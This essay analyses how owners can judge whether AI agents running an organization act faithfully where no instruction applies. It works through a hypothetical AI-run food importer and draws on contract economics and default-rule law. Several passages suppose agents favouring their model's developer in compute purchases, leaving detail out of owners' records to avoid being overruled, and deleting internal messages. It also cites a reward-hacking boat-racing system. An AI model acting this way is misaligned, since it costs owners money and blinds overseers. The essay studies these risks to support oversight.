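# Judging the faithfulness of AI-run organizations where their principals gave no direction

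## Gaps in what principals direct, and why they matter for AI-run organizations

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf, and under whose direction, someone else (the agent) acts. For example, a house seller is the principal of her estate agent, and a client is the principal of a lawyer. American law treats the relation as fiduciary, meaning that the agent must act for the principal's benefit. According to the Restatement of Agency, the standard summary of that law, both sides also agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control (quoted in Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2025).

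Software does not consent to anything in that sense, and nobody can fine it or send it to prison. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, therefore warn against treating a software agent as the equivalent of a human one. But a principal who delegates a task to either kind of agent cannot spell out every detail beforehand. So "agent" can reasonably mean any person or AI system that acts for a principal. An "AI agent" is the software kind, typically a large language model with tools that let it send email, run programs and pay bills.

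An AI-run organization is a firm, office or other body in which AI agents make most of the day-to-day decisions. A few small ones already exist. Andon Labs, a safety startup, leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and put an AI agent named Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna's only instruction was to open a store there and run it profitably, as Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Larger organizations divide the work among several agents. In the shops and cafés that Lichtenberg describes in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), a lead agent oversees sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective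 but less aligned than individual agents*, use the narrower term "AI Organizations" for systems of language-model agents that hold different roles, communicate and work toward a common goal. A shop under one AI manager would not meet that definition, although its owners face much the same problem of judging decisions on which they gave no direction.

For now, people still do some of the work in AI-run organizations. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker, people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out themselves. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic nonetheless expects some institutions to become agent-only where agents beat people on speed or cost.

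### An invented food importer

In this hypothetical example, AI agents run a chilled and frozen food importer for its two owners. The owners have specified in writing which goods the company may trade in, a minimum margin of 12 percent on every sale, and a borrowing limit of $2 million.

Where one of these instructions applies, it is easy to state what faithfulness requires. A sale at a 9 percent margin violates the instructions, and so does a loan that takes the company's debt to $2.3 million. People may disagree about how to read an instruction, such as whether the margin accounts for freight, but anyone judging the agents has a text to compare their conduct with.

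Four other matters are harder.

The owners did address idle cash, telling the agents to invest it "as you see fit". They thought about the subject and left the choice to the agents. Because they didn't say which investments to choose, a bank deposit, a government bond and a fund of shares all comply with the instruction.

The owners wrote nothing about how long the company should keep its internal records, such as the messages its agents send one another and their notes on why they picked one fishery over another. Deleting these records early saves a little on storage, but it also removes most of what the owners would need to check on the agents.

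Then a port closes with the company's refrigerated cargo inside, a situation neither owner had imagined. The agents can pay for power and wait, try to move the containers out by road, or write off the cargo and claim on the insurance.

Last, the agents need computing power, and two suppliers offer it at the same price on the same terms. One of them also developed the model the agents run on. The owners lose nothing on any single purchase, whichever supplier the agents choose. Over a few years, though, the agents' choices could send a good deal of money to the developer, because computing is a significant expense for such a firm. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reports that the fees for running the café's AI manager match or exceed the day's revenue on many days.

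All four decisions are gaps, meaning that nothing the principals said or wrote settles them. The cash is a gap even though the owners mentioned it, because a reader of their document still could not work out which investment they wanted. The four gaps differ in ways that affect how to judge them. The owners deliberately left the choice of investment open, and they never imagined that the port would close. It is hard to know whether they had a view about the records or the computing supplier.

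### Why most decisions fall in gaps

Principals leave gaps even in very small tasks. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail but does not name the courier. Under agency law, the agent has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to need. The broader the goal, the more the principal leaves unspecified. Kolt considers a user who instructs an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The user does not specify whether the agent may use any platform, whether and how often it must report back, or whether it may pass work on to other agents.

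More careful drafting can close only some of the gaps in what principals direct. Economists who study incomplete contracts hold that it is routinely impossible to write a contract that covers every situation that may arise, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the same is true of the objectives people give to AI systems.

Nobody has measured what share of an organization's decisions its principals' directions leave open. The closest figures come from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions between people and the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) but only 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each message from a person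 set off about ten actions by the agent on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

These numbers are an imperfect measure of gaps. An AI classifier decided who had made each decision, and a decision made by the agent isn't necessarily a gap, since an earlier instruction may already have settled it. But the analysis covers only sessions with a person at the keyboard, and an AI-run organization spends most of its time without one, so its principals probably make a smaller share of the decisions than Claude Code's users do.

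The little evidence from an actual business points the same way. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna, an AI manager, reports making dozens of decisions a day on matters such as orders, prices and staff schedules, most of them without human input. It reports taking only matters such as broken tools and strategic uncertainties to "the Board". Luna is describing its own work in a post that answers skeptics, so this is weak evidence about the exact division of labor. Still, Luna started with a single instruction, to open a store and make a profit, which leaves open decisions such as whether to stock tinned seafood.

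Dozens of decisions a day is also the low end. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents working on one mathematical proof. If the importer had that many agents and each made just three decisions a day, an owner who spent one minute on each decision would need 50 hours to review a day's 3,000 decisions. Even if the two owners split the work, each would need 25 hours. The owners could write more rules instead, and they should for decisions that come up often. But they can only write rules for cases they have thought of, and if they foresaw and settled everything, they would no longer be delegating very much.

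Most of the 3,000 decisions will be trivial, such as which courier takes a parcel. But the trivial decisions and the important ones look alike to the owners, because neither kind involves an instruction that the agents could have broken.

### Faithful compared with what?

Judging whether a decision in a gap is faithful requires a baseline to compare it with. Where an instruction exists, the instruction is the baseline. In a gap, somebody has to supply one. It might be what these two owners would have said if asked, what most owners of such firms would want, or what the company did before while the owners watched and did not object. Contract law has long dealt with a version of this problem through default rules, which fill a gap unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

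The choice of baseline can determine whether a practice is judged faithful. Suppose the importer deletes its agents' messages after 30 days. If the baseline is industry practice, and most food importers keep such records for a year, 30 days looks short, perhaps suspiciously so. If the baseline is the company's own practice, and it has always deleted messages after 30 days, and the owners knew and never complained, the deletion needs no explanation. If the baseline is what the two owners would have said, the answer depends on them, and they may disagree.

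A duty of loyalty rules out some choices that no instruction covers, but it leaves others open. Riedl and Desai describe this duty as the law's general way of dealing with the fact that principals cannot make every desire explicit. It requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything it does within the relationship. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500, and an AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450 but takes the $450 offer because the agent's provider has a deal with the seller. The purchase is disloyal even though no instruction forbids it. It is also a self-favoring choice, one that gives the organization, its AI agents or their developer more money, power, security or freedom than the baseline would. But the duty does not settle whether a loyal agent puts the importer's cash into deposits or bonds, since either could be an honest attempt to serve the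 owners. It helps even less with two equal computing offers, because the owners lose nothing if the agent takes the developer's offer.

One question is which baseline applies in a gap. Another is whether an organization's choices in gaps can reveal that it has drifted away from its principals. Drift might show only there. Breaches of written instructions are comparatively easy to spot, so an organization could keep respecting the margin floor and the borrowing limit while its conduct changed everywhere else, and the owners would see no breach. But conduct in gaps also changes for innocent reasons, such as when storage becomes more expensive or a supplier's service gets worse. With no instruction to compare the conduct with, an innocent change and a worrying one can look the same.

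### Drift, lean and error

An organization drifts when its conduct moves away over time from what its principals direct or want. Writers on AI agents differ over what an agent drifts from. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to stray progressively from its initial objective. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents into types of failure. They instead count behavior that drifts, over repeated interaction, from the agent's intended role or from what the user currently wants.

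The two definitions conflict when principals change their minds. Suppose the importer's owners grow cautious and tell the agents so, and the agents move the cash from shares into deposits. The company has left its starting point, but it would be unreasonable to call that drift, because the company is doing exactly what the owners want. Principals' current wishes are the better point of comparison, though they are harder to observe.

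Drift does not have to benefit the agent. Wang and colleagues list as drift an incident in which people talked an AI agent running a vending business into giveaways and prices of zero over three weeks, until the business went broke. Drift can also occur without any single agent changing. If the importer replaces the model behind its agents with a newer one that makes worse choices for the owners, the organization's conduct has drifted even though neither model's behavior changed.

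Unlike drift, a lean can be there from the start: an organization may favor some kind of choice from its first day and never change. Shen and colleagues gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. On average, the teams did better on business goals but followed the developer's behavior guidelines less closely. If owners had used such a team from the beginning, it would have a lean but no drift. The lean might be the more serious problem, and owners who looked only for changes would miss it.

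Plain error is also different, because the agent fails at what it was itself trying to do. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop and then lost track of it, while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. When Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess the worker again, Luna recommended parting ways. That looks more like a lapse of memory than a change in what the agent was aiming at, though from outside it could pass for a gradual slackening of standards. An agent that honestly tries to make a profit and fails is not unfaithful either. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) likewise separates breaches due to faulty data or botched execution from drift before measuring drift.

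The computing supplier shows how the three fit together. Count the share of equal offers in which the importer picks the model's developer. Roughly,

share picked = baseline + lean + drift so far + error

where drift is zero at the start and error scatters in both directions. Say the baseline is one half. If the developer gets 70 percent of the choices from the first month onward, that is a lean of 20 percentage points. If it gets 50 percent in the first year and 70 percent in the second, that is drift of the same size. A single contract that goes to the developer because an agent misread the other quotation is an error. The scheme is too neat in one respect. If the agents misread the other supplier's price format every time, the errors all fall on one side, and from the totals alone they look just like a lean.

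The 50 percent baseline is open to question, because staying with one supplier saves the trouble of switching and a sensible owner might want every contract to go to the same firm. If the baseline is 60 percent instead, the lean shrinks from 20 points to 10. The rise from 50 to 70 percent between the two years is still 20 points, because a constant error in the baseline cancels out when one year is subtracted from the other. A claim about drift can therefore be sound despite some uncertainty about the baseline that would undermine a claim about a lean, but only if the baseline is the same in both years. If the other supplier had a string of outages in the second year, the owners themselves would have wanted more of the contracts to go to the developer, and some or all of the 20-point rise would not be drift.

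## Economic theory on who decides what a contract leaves open

We can ask who was entitled to choose the importer's computing supplier before we ask whether its agents chose the right one. Economists have studied the first question since the 1950s, mostly by looking at employers and workers or at firms that trade with each other. Their theories assume that people want different things and respond to money, so some results apply to AI agents better than others.

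### Why contracts have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect reasons why real contracts are never complete. People cannot foresee everything. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete until a hurricane wipes out the crop. Thinking through and drafting terms for rare cases can also cost more than it is worth. And some terms would be useless because no court could check whether a party had kept them. Economists call a fact verifiable if a party can prove it to a court. Two firms may both know what one of them spends to mine a ton of coal but be unable to prove the figure to a judge.

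The importer has a gap of each sort. Neither owner imagined the port closing. A rule on how long to keep the agents' messages would have been easy to write, but the owners may not have thought it worth writing. The choice of computing supplier would be hard to govern even with a rule. If the owners had told the agents to choose "on merit alone" and two offers were equal, it would be very hard to prove that an agent took the developer's offer for some other reason.

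Parties leave some gaps deliberately. They may expect to know more later, or trust a court to fill the gap sensibly. A party may also not mention a missing case because doing so would reveal private information, a problem that some default rules address.

### Orders and ownership

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, distinguished a sales contract from an employment contract. Under a sales contract, the importer might pay a firm to scrub the cold store every Friday. Under an employment contract, it pays a worker a wage and decides later whether he scrubs, unloads or counts stock. Simon defined the boss as having authority over the worker when the worker lets the boss select what the worker does, a definition Aghion and Tirole (1997) quote in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In general, the worker accepts only selections within a certain range, his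 "area of acceptance". Simon's model shows when the employment contract is the better choice and how far the employer's authority should reach. Roughly, it is better to postpone the choice of task when the employer doesn't yet know which task it will need and the worker doesn't much mind which one he does.

In Simon's account, the boss decides what the contract leaves open by giving an order when the time comes. The importer's owners can do that too, but with 3,000 decisions a day they rarely will.

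Grossman and Hart (1986) argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that when a contract has no term on a matter, the owner of the asset decides. They divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else and which economists also call residual control rights. Suppose a publisher has ordered a certain number of copies of a book from a printer. If the publisher later wants a second print run and the contract doesn't provide for one, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

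Who holds such rights matters because people plan around them. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes an owner who builds a power plant next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can tell in advance which will matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. The mine may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal, which is cheaper to produce, and it can charge the owner a high price to switch to low-ash coal. An owner who expects this may decide not to build there.

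If the plant buys the mine, it can order low-ash coal. But the mine's manager is now an employee who needs permission to try her ideas, and she has less reason to come up with any because the plant can demand a share of the gains. Who should own the mine depends on which loss is bigger. In the theory Hart built with Sanford Grossman and later with John Moore, the two sides always reach an efficient bargain once they can see what the contract left out. The loss occurs earlier, when one side invests too little because it expects to give up some of the gains in that bargain.

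The importer's owners may therefore decide every open question about the company's cash, cargo and records, because they own them. The agents own nothing, and any authority they have in a gap comes from the owners. But if the importer only rents the AI model behind the agents, the developer may retire an old version whenever it likes, unless the rental agreement covers this. The harm to the importer depends on how easily it can switch to another model. Hart makes a similar point that the plant would gain little by buying the mine if nobody could replace the mine's manager.

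Hart's other main example, from work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, is closer to the problem of faithfulness. Governments write detailed contracts with private prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care and education. The three economists argue that these contracts still leave much open about the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, and a government that checked only for breaches of contract would find nothing wrong. They cite some evidence that private prisons are more violent.

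### Could a cleverer contract do without foresight?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, objected that this theory is hard to reconcile with its own assumptions. It assumes that the parties cannot describe future events but can still estimate what they stand to gain or lose, since otherwise they could not decide how much to invest. Maskin and Tirole argued that the parties can therefore write a contract about those gains and losses, and fill in the physical details once they know them.

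In their simplest illustration, a seller will supply one good to a buyer. The right good will be worth, say, $100 to the buyer and any other good nothing, but nobody can yet describe the right one. Under the contract, the seller will later propose a good, which the buyer can either accept for $100 or reject and pay nothing. The seller makes money only by proposing the right good, so neither party has to foresee what it will be. A payment at the outset can divide the gains however the two like.

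Getting a truthful report is harder when one side has a reason to lie. Hart explains the remedy with the coal mine. Suppose the manager's pay rises with her reported costs, and she reports $60 a ton when the true figure is $40. The power plant can challenge her and name $40. The manager then pays a large fine and must choose whether to supply coal at $50, halfway between the two figures. If her true cost is $40, she makes money by supplying at that price. Her choice to supply proves that she lied, and the plant collects the fine. If her cost really were $60, she would lose $10 a ton, so she would refuse, and the plant would pay a fine for its false challenge. Because both sides foresee this, the manager reports her true cost and the plant does not challenge it.

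Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied with a model meant to make the idea of incomplete contracts rigorous. Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, studied a buyer and seller with many possible trades, only one of which will prove worthwhile. If the two cannot commit to not renegotiating, the advantage of even the most elaborate contract over an incomplete one disappears as the number of possible trades grows.

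Renegotiation can undermine the scheme because the scheme relies on threats. When a challenge fails, the money goes to a third party, and the two sides would rather cancel the contract and share the money. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had already found that the freedom to renegotiate severely limits what a contract can do to revise its own terms. Maskin and Tirole answered that rational parties could register their contract publicly and bar later changes. They also showed that if the parties dislike risk, fines of uncertain size can make the scheme work even with renegotiation.

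Hart later conceded that rescuing the original theory requires assuming that the parties are indifferent to risk, cannot involve third parties and can always renegotiate, and he is not very comfortable with those assumptions. But 18 years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he also knew of no case in which anyone had used one of their schemes, and he concluded that real people are not as rational as either side's models require. Maskin and Tirole accept that the costs of foreseeing and drafting matter in practice. Both sides agree that contracts have gaps, but they disagree about how to explain them.

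The objection is weaker for an AI-run organization. The schemes need both sides to learn what happened, and the importer's owners often won't. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that their result holds when only one side knows, but they do not prove it. The schemes also rely on fines, which do little to an AI agent that has no money of its own.

One of Maskin and Tirole's exceptions is relevant here, though. Suppose a widget comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if he shirked, and nobody cares about the color itself. If the parties foresee this, they can tie the worker's pay to the color. If they don't, they can't make up for it by asking later, because by then the color affects nobody's gains and no scheme can give them a reason to report it truthfully. The importer's internal messages are like the widget's color. They show how the agents did their work but are of little other use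 to the business, so owners who want them as evidence need to ask for them at the start.

### Who decides in practice

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). In their example, shareholders have the right to replace a company's board, but the board often follows the top executives, who in turn rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

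In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is any good. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her favorite project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favorite. She accepts, because that project is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before counting the cost of finding out, her expected gain is

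EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose one of the importer's owners properly investigates 5 percent of the proposals that reach her, the agents are informed about 90 percent of them, and α is 0.8. The agents' favorite then goes ahead in about 86 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.9), although the owner could have overruled it in any of them. Her expected gain is about 0.73B.

She has good reason to approve, because rejecting proposals without knowing more would usually leave her worse off. But her approval is weak evidence that a decision was faithful, since she would have approved the agents' favorite project whether or not it was the best one for her.

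In this model, closer supervision gives an agent less reason to inform himself, because his proposal counts only when the principal is uninformed. If the owner investigated half of all proposals and the agents responded by informing themselves about only half, her expected gain would be 0.70B, slightly less than before, for far more work. An AI agent probably would not slacken for this reason, since it may have no private benefit at stake.

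Another of Aghion and Tirole's results might carry over more easily. When interests differ enough, an agent may tell the principal less if she holds the formal authority, because she could use the information to overrule him. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly suggest that an advanced AI system's behavior could depend on what it believes people know, which could affect what it chooses to share with them. In that case, agents that preferred the developer's computing would have a reason to leave detail out of the owners' records.

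### How much discretion to give a biased agent

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal either hands over a whole decision or keeps it. A principal could also allow the agent some choices and forbid others. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this delegation problem, and a simple version requires little more than school algebra.

The importer spends y million dollars a year on computing. The right amount, θ million, is what the owners would spend if they knew as much about the workload as the agents do. The agents know θ, but the owners know only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The owners' loss is (y − θ)², so large mistakes hurt them disproportionately. The agents want to spend θ + b, where b is their bias. If b = 0.1, they want to spend $100,000 more than the right amount every year.

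If the owners allow no discretion, the best they can do is fix spending at $500,000, the average of θ. Their expected loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If they allow full discretion, the agents overspend by b every time and the loss is b², or 0.010. The loss is less than an eighth as large under full discretion because the agents' knowledge of the workload reduces it by much more than their bias increases it.

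The owners can do a little better with a cap. The best one is at 1 − b, or $900,000. When θ is below 0.8, the cap makes no difference and the loss is still 0.010. When θ is above 0.8, the agents spend exactly $900,000, which is too much in some years and too little in others. Adding up the two parts gives

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

which is about 0.0087 for b = 0.1. The cap belongs at 1 − b because that is the average right amount in the years when the cap binds. A lower cap would block too much spending that the owners want, and a higher one would let through too much that they don't.

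| What the owners allow | Expected loss if b = 0.1 | Expected loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No discretion (always $500,000) | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Best cap (1 − b) | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

With the larger bias, full discretion is worse for the owners than no discretion, but a cap of $700,000 is better than either. Once the bias b reaches 0.5, the best cap is $500,000, and the owners do just as well by fixing the amount there.

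The cap does little to correct the agents' bias. With b = 0.1, it doesn't bind in four years out of five, and in those years the agents overspend by the full $100,000. Averaged over all years, they overspend by $80,000. An auditor who checked the accounts against the cap would still find full compliance every year.

Nor can the owners read the bias off a single year's spending. Suppose the agents spend $600,000. They may be biased agents in a year when $500,000 was right, or perfectly faithful ones in a year when $600,000 was right. To tell which, the owners would have to know θ, and they delegated the decision because they don't. (Many choices together can reveal more, given some idea of what θ should average.)

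The model assumes that the owners know b, which works in their favor. If they set the cap at $900,000 because they believe b is 0.1, but it is actually 0.3, their expected loss is about 0.063 instead of the 0.054 they could have had. They would also have no obvious way to discover the mistake.

Whether the extra $100,000 is unfaithful is debatable. Owners who know about the bias would still delegate, so one could say they accepted the overspending. But they accepted it only because they couldn't get the agents' knowledge without it. They would prefer the same agents with b = 0, which suggests that they tolerated the overspending without wanting it.

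### Misspecified rewards as incomplete contracts

In models like Holmström's, the bias comes from the agent's own interests, but an AI system need not have any. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system and its designer share the same goal in principle, because the designer sets it. The reward, the numerical score that designers use to train a system, can still introduce bias. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

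Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a misspecified reward of this kind as an incomplete contract. Designers fail to think of some side effects, just as contract parties fail to think of some events. There are also goals that no known training method can turn into a reward, much as there are facts that no court can verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should plan for misspecified rewards.

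Two results from economics then apply. The first is that rewarding what is easy to measure can damage work that is hard to measure. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores may lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, and a fixed salary can work better. Agents under pressure to meet the importer's 12 percent minimum margin might similarly cut back on whatever the owners forgot to write down, such as keeping records. The second result is that it is sometimes best to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of its decisions. The equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the owners' full set of values, which nobody knows how to write down.

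Their main argument is that courts and customs add unwritten terms to a person's contract, while a robot's reward has no such support. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase that appears in its path. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because she expects to pay for the damage or to lose her job or her reputation, and because she would feel bad about breaking it.

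Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. They consider it as impossible to write a community's norms into these systems as to write a complete contract. Breaking the vase may be acceptable, for example, if the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-wrote, extends the 2018 argument to language models. These models absorb many signals about norms from their training text, so the vase is probably a smaller problem for them than for the robot. Stanczak and colleagues think the models are still weak on rules that depend on context. For example, a model asked for ideas for an evening out might suggest a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol.

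They also propose treating the gaps in a model's objectives as an opportunity to involve a wide range of people in deciding how it should behave. That may be attractive for a model that serves the public, but it raises a difficulty for the importer, because the more outsiders help fill the gaps, the further the result may be from what the two owners want.

Kolt notes that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave out the common law of agency and wrote before today's AI agents existed. He also doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. If he is right, Aghion and Tirole's model is too optimistic for this setting, because it assumes the principal can always become better informed by making more effort.

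In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose building the missing outside structure directly. A registry would tie each AI agent to an identified legal person, and a system would check machine-readable legal instruments whenever the agent acts. These instruments could bring in the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the AI system itself to anticipate society's reaction, whereas Blycha and colleagues want an external check that works whatever the system has learned. They list empirical validation of their design among the open questions. The check would help most where the law imposes a requirement. If the importer's agents always gave equal contracts to the developer, each purchase could well still pass.

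### The right to decide and the right decision

The theory is fairly clear that the importer's owners may decide. They have every right over the company's assets that they have not given away and that the law has not taken from them. They can delegate decisions to the agents and take them back. If the agents pay for emergency power at the closed port, they are spending the owners' money under the owners' authority, and the owners could have ordered something else.

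The theory doesn't explain what the agents should do with that authority. The delegation model takes the faithful choice, θ, as given, but at the closed port there may be no single θ. If asked, one owner might have paid to save the cargo while the other claimed on the insurance. An economist can calculate what a bad choice cost the owners only after somebody has settled what the right choice was.

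## Default rules as candidate baselines for unaddressed decisions

Judges often have to decide matters that the parties never settled. If a sales contract does not name a place of delivery, American law sets the seller's place of business as the default. If the contract names no price, a court can set a reasonable one. Both are default rules, which apply only where the parties have not agreed otherwise, whereas immutable rules apply whatever the parties agree. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the main American statute on sales, a seller can disclaim the usual warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use, but neither side can contract out of the duty to act in good faith.

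The importer is subject to both kinds of rule. Tax law requires the company to keep its accounts for some years, and the owners cannot waive that requirement. If no law covers how long its agents must keep the messages they send one another, anyone judging how long they keep them needs a default.

### Why the gap is there

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner gave the theory of default rules its modern form in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). Most economically minded lawyers then thought that courts should fill a gap in a contract with a majoritarian default, the term most parties in that position would choose, because this spares most people from having to write it themselves. Ayres and Gertner argued that the right way to fill a gap depends on why it exists.

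When the parties left a term out because writing it would have cost more than it was worth, a majoritarian default is suitable, as is one that a court tailors to the two parties. Sometimes, though, one party stays silent because it benefits from the gap. For such gaps, Ayres and Gertner proposed penalty defaults, which work against one party, usually the better informed, so that it will speak up to avoid them.

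Their leading example is the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A flour mill's crankshaft broke, and the owners sent it by carrier to engineers who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it several days late, which kept the mill idle for longer, and the owners sued for the lost profits. The court allowed only losses that would ordinarily follow from such a delay, or that both sides could have had in mind when they made the contract. The judges reasoned that in most cases a late shaft would not stop a mill. The carrier did not know that it would stop this one, so it did not owe the profits.

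Ayres and Gertner read the rule as penalizing a miller for not telling the carrier what a delay would cost him, which he knows and the carrier does not. If he tells the carrier the parcel is urgent, the carrier can charge more and take more care.

Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, set out the mechanism in a small model. Carriers serve shippers who would lose a little from a delay and shippers who would lose a lot, and cannot tell them apart. If the default pays everyone only the small loss, a high-value shipper will ask for a better contract when

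v_H − v_L > p_H − p_L + c

Here v_H and v_L are what full and limited protection are worth to her, p_H and p_L are their prices, and c is the cost of negotiating. Suppose full protection is worth $900 to her and limited protection $200, and that full protection adds $300 to the price and costs $100 to negotiate. She gains $700 in value for $400, so she asks for it. Her request shows that she is a high-value shipper, and the others' silence shows that they are low-value ones. If the default instead covered everyone's full loss, she would already have full protection at an average price and no reason to say anything.

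Several scholars doubt that this works outside the model. In *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, Adler (1999) objected that the theory treats the damages from a breach as certain when they depend partly on chance. Shippers with different risks may then all accept the same default, so the carrier learns nothing. But in *Hadley reprise*, Adler agreed "emphatically" that a penalty default can sometimes make the parties reveal their type, perhaps in a broad range of circumstances.

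Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, denied that courts use penalty defaults. One could argue, for example, that the limited liability in *Hadley* is what most shippers want, if most of them lose little from a delay and would rather not pay for more protection. Maskin, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, set the history aside and asked whether theory gives any reason to have penalty defaults. Ayres replied to both in *Ya-Huh*, arguing that penalty defaults do exist and that they should.

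The importer's owners can adopt a penalty default even if no court ever has, so the historical dispute matters little to them. Ayres made a related point to Posner in 2003, when he denied that leading contract scholars were trying to predict the content of existing law.

Schwartz and Scott make a more practical objection, which is that whoever writes a penalty default has to know which terms might be efficient, which side has the private information and how that side will respond to each possible rule. They think the professors and lawyers who draft uniform laws for the whole American economy cannot know this. They also note that a rule is easier to get right when its domain is smaller. A rule for one food importer has a very small domain.

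### What most owners would want

A majoritarian baseline for the importer would be the usual practice of similar companies. Its great advantage is that an auditor who has never met the owners can apply it by surveying a hundred importers, and the agents cannot easily influence the result.

But a majority's preference for a rule does not show that the rule is the best one on average. Schwartz and Scott give an example that is easiest to follow with 300 firms. Two hundred prefer rule A, which is worth 100 to each of them, and the other hundred prefer rule B. If B is worth 220 to each firm in the minority, B creates 22,000 in total and A only 20,000, so B is the better default. If the minority also gets 50 per firm from A, the total for A rises to 25,000 and A is better. If instead B is worth 175 to each minority firm and A costs each of them 50, A yields 15,000 and B 17,500, so B is better.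 Schwartz and Scott also add the cost of contracting out, which differs between firms, and point out that all these quantities change over time.

The right rule also differs between trades. A buyer of wheat, which spoils, should report defects sooner than a buyer of machinery. A drafter can avoid choosing a number of days by requiring notice within a "reasonable" time, but that leaves the decision to whoever judges the case later. Telling the importer's agents to keep messages for a reasonable time would have the same drawback.

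Schwartz and Scott think courts are better than drafting committees at making default rules, though not because judges are wiser. A court tries a rule in one trade, then in another, and the rule survives only while firms keep leaving the gap it fills. When firms dislike a rule, they write it out of their contracts, as American manufacturers began to do with the implied warranty in the 1930s. This process has produced only a few rules, mostly general ones such as the rule that a disappointed buyer is owed the difference between the contract price and the market price.

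A developer whose agents run thousands of firms could imitate the process by trying a default and counting how many owners overrule it. The count would be informative only if the owners knew about the default. A firm that signs a contract has at least had the chance to read it, but the importer's owners may not know that their agents' messages exist.

Burton (2016), in *Collapsing Illusions*, doubts that there is usually a majority to find, because adequate data rarely exist and it is unclear whose preferences should count. For the importer, the relevant group might be food importers, companies with two owners or companies run by AI agents. Very few companies are run by AI agents, and food importers have little experience with records of this kind, because people don't write down their reasoning for every purchase.

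Burton adds that contract terms work in combination. In his example, a seller promises a new sailboat "of the first quality", but the buyer must accept the boat whatever its defects, report them within seven days, settle for repair or replacement, and bring any lawsuit within thirty days of delivery. Together these terms make the promise worth very little. Similarly, deleting messages after 30 days may be harmless in a company whose owners inspect them every week and alarming in one whose owners look once a year. An auditor who compared only the retention periods would treat the two companies alike.

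### What these owners would want

A tailored baseline is the choice the importer's own two owners would have made. Lawyers call this the hypothetical bargain, in which a court supplies the term the parties would have agreed on if they had considered the matter.

The terms the parties did write are the usual evidence. Schwartz and Scott describe franchise contracts that list many specific duties and then require the franchisee to use "best efforts" in running the business. When something unexpected happens, a court can infer the parties' aims from the specific duties and judge the franchisee's efforts by those aims. The importer's minimum margin and borrowing limit suggest that its owners are cautious, which favors a bank deposit over a fund of shares. These terms are much weaker evidence of whether the owners would pay to store old messages.

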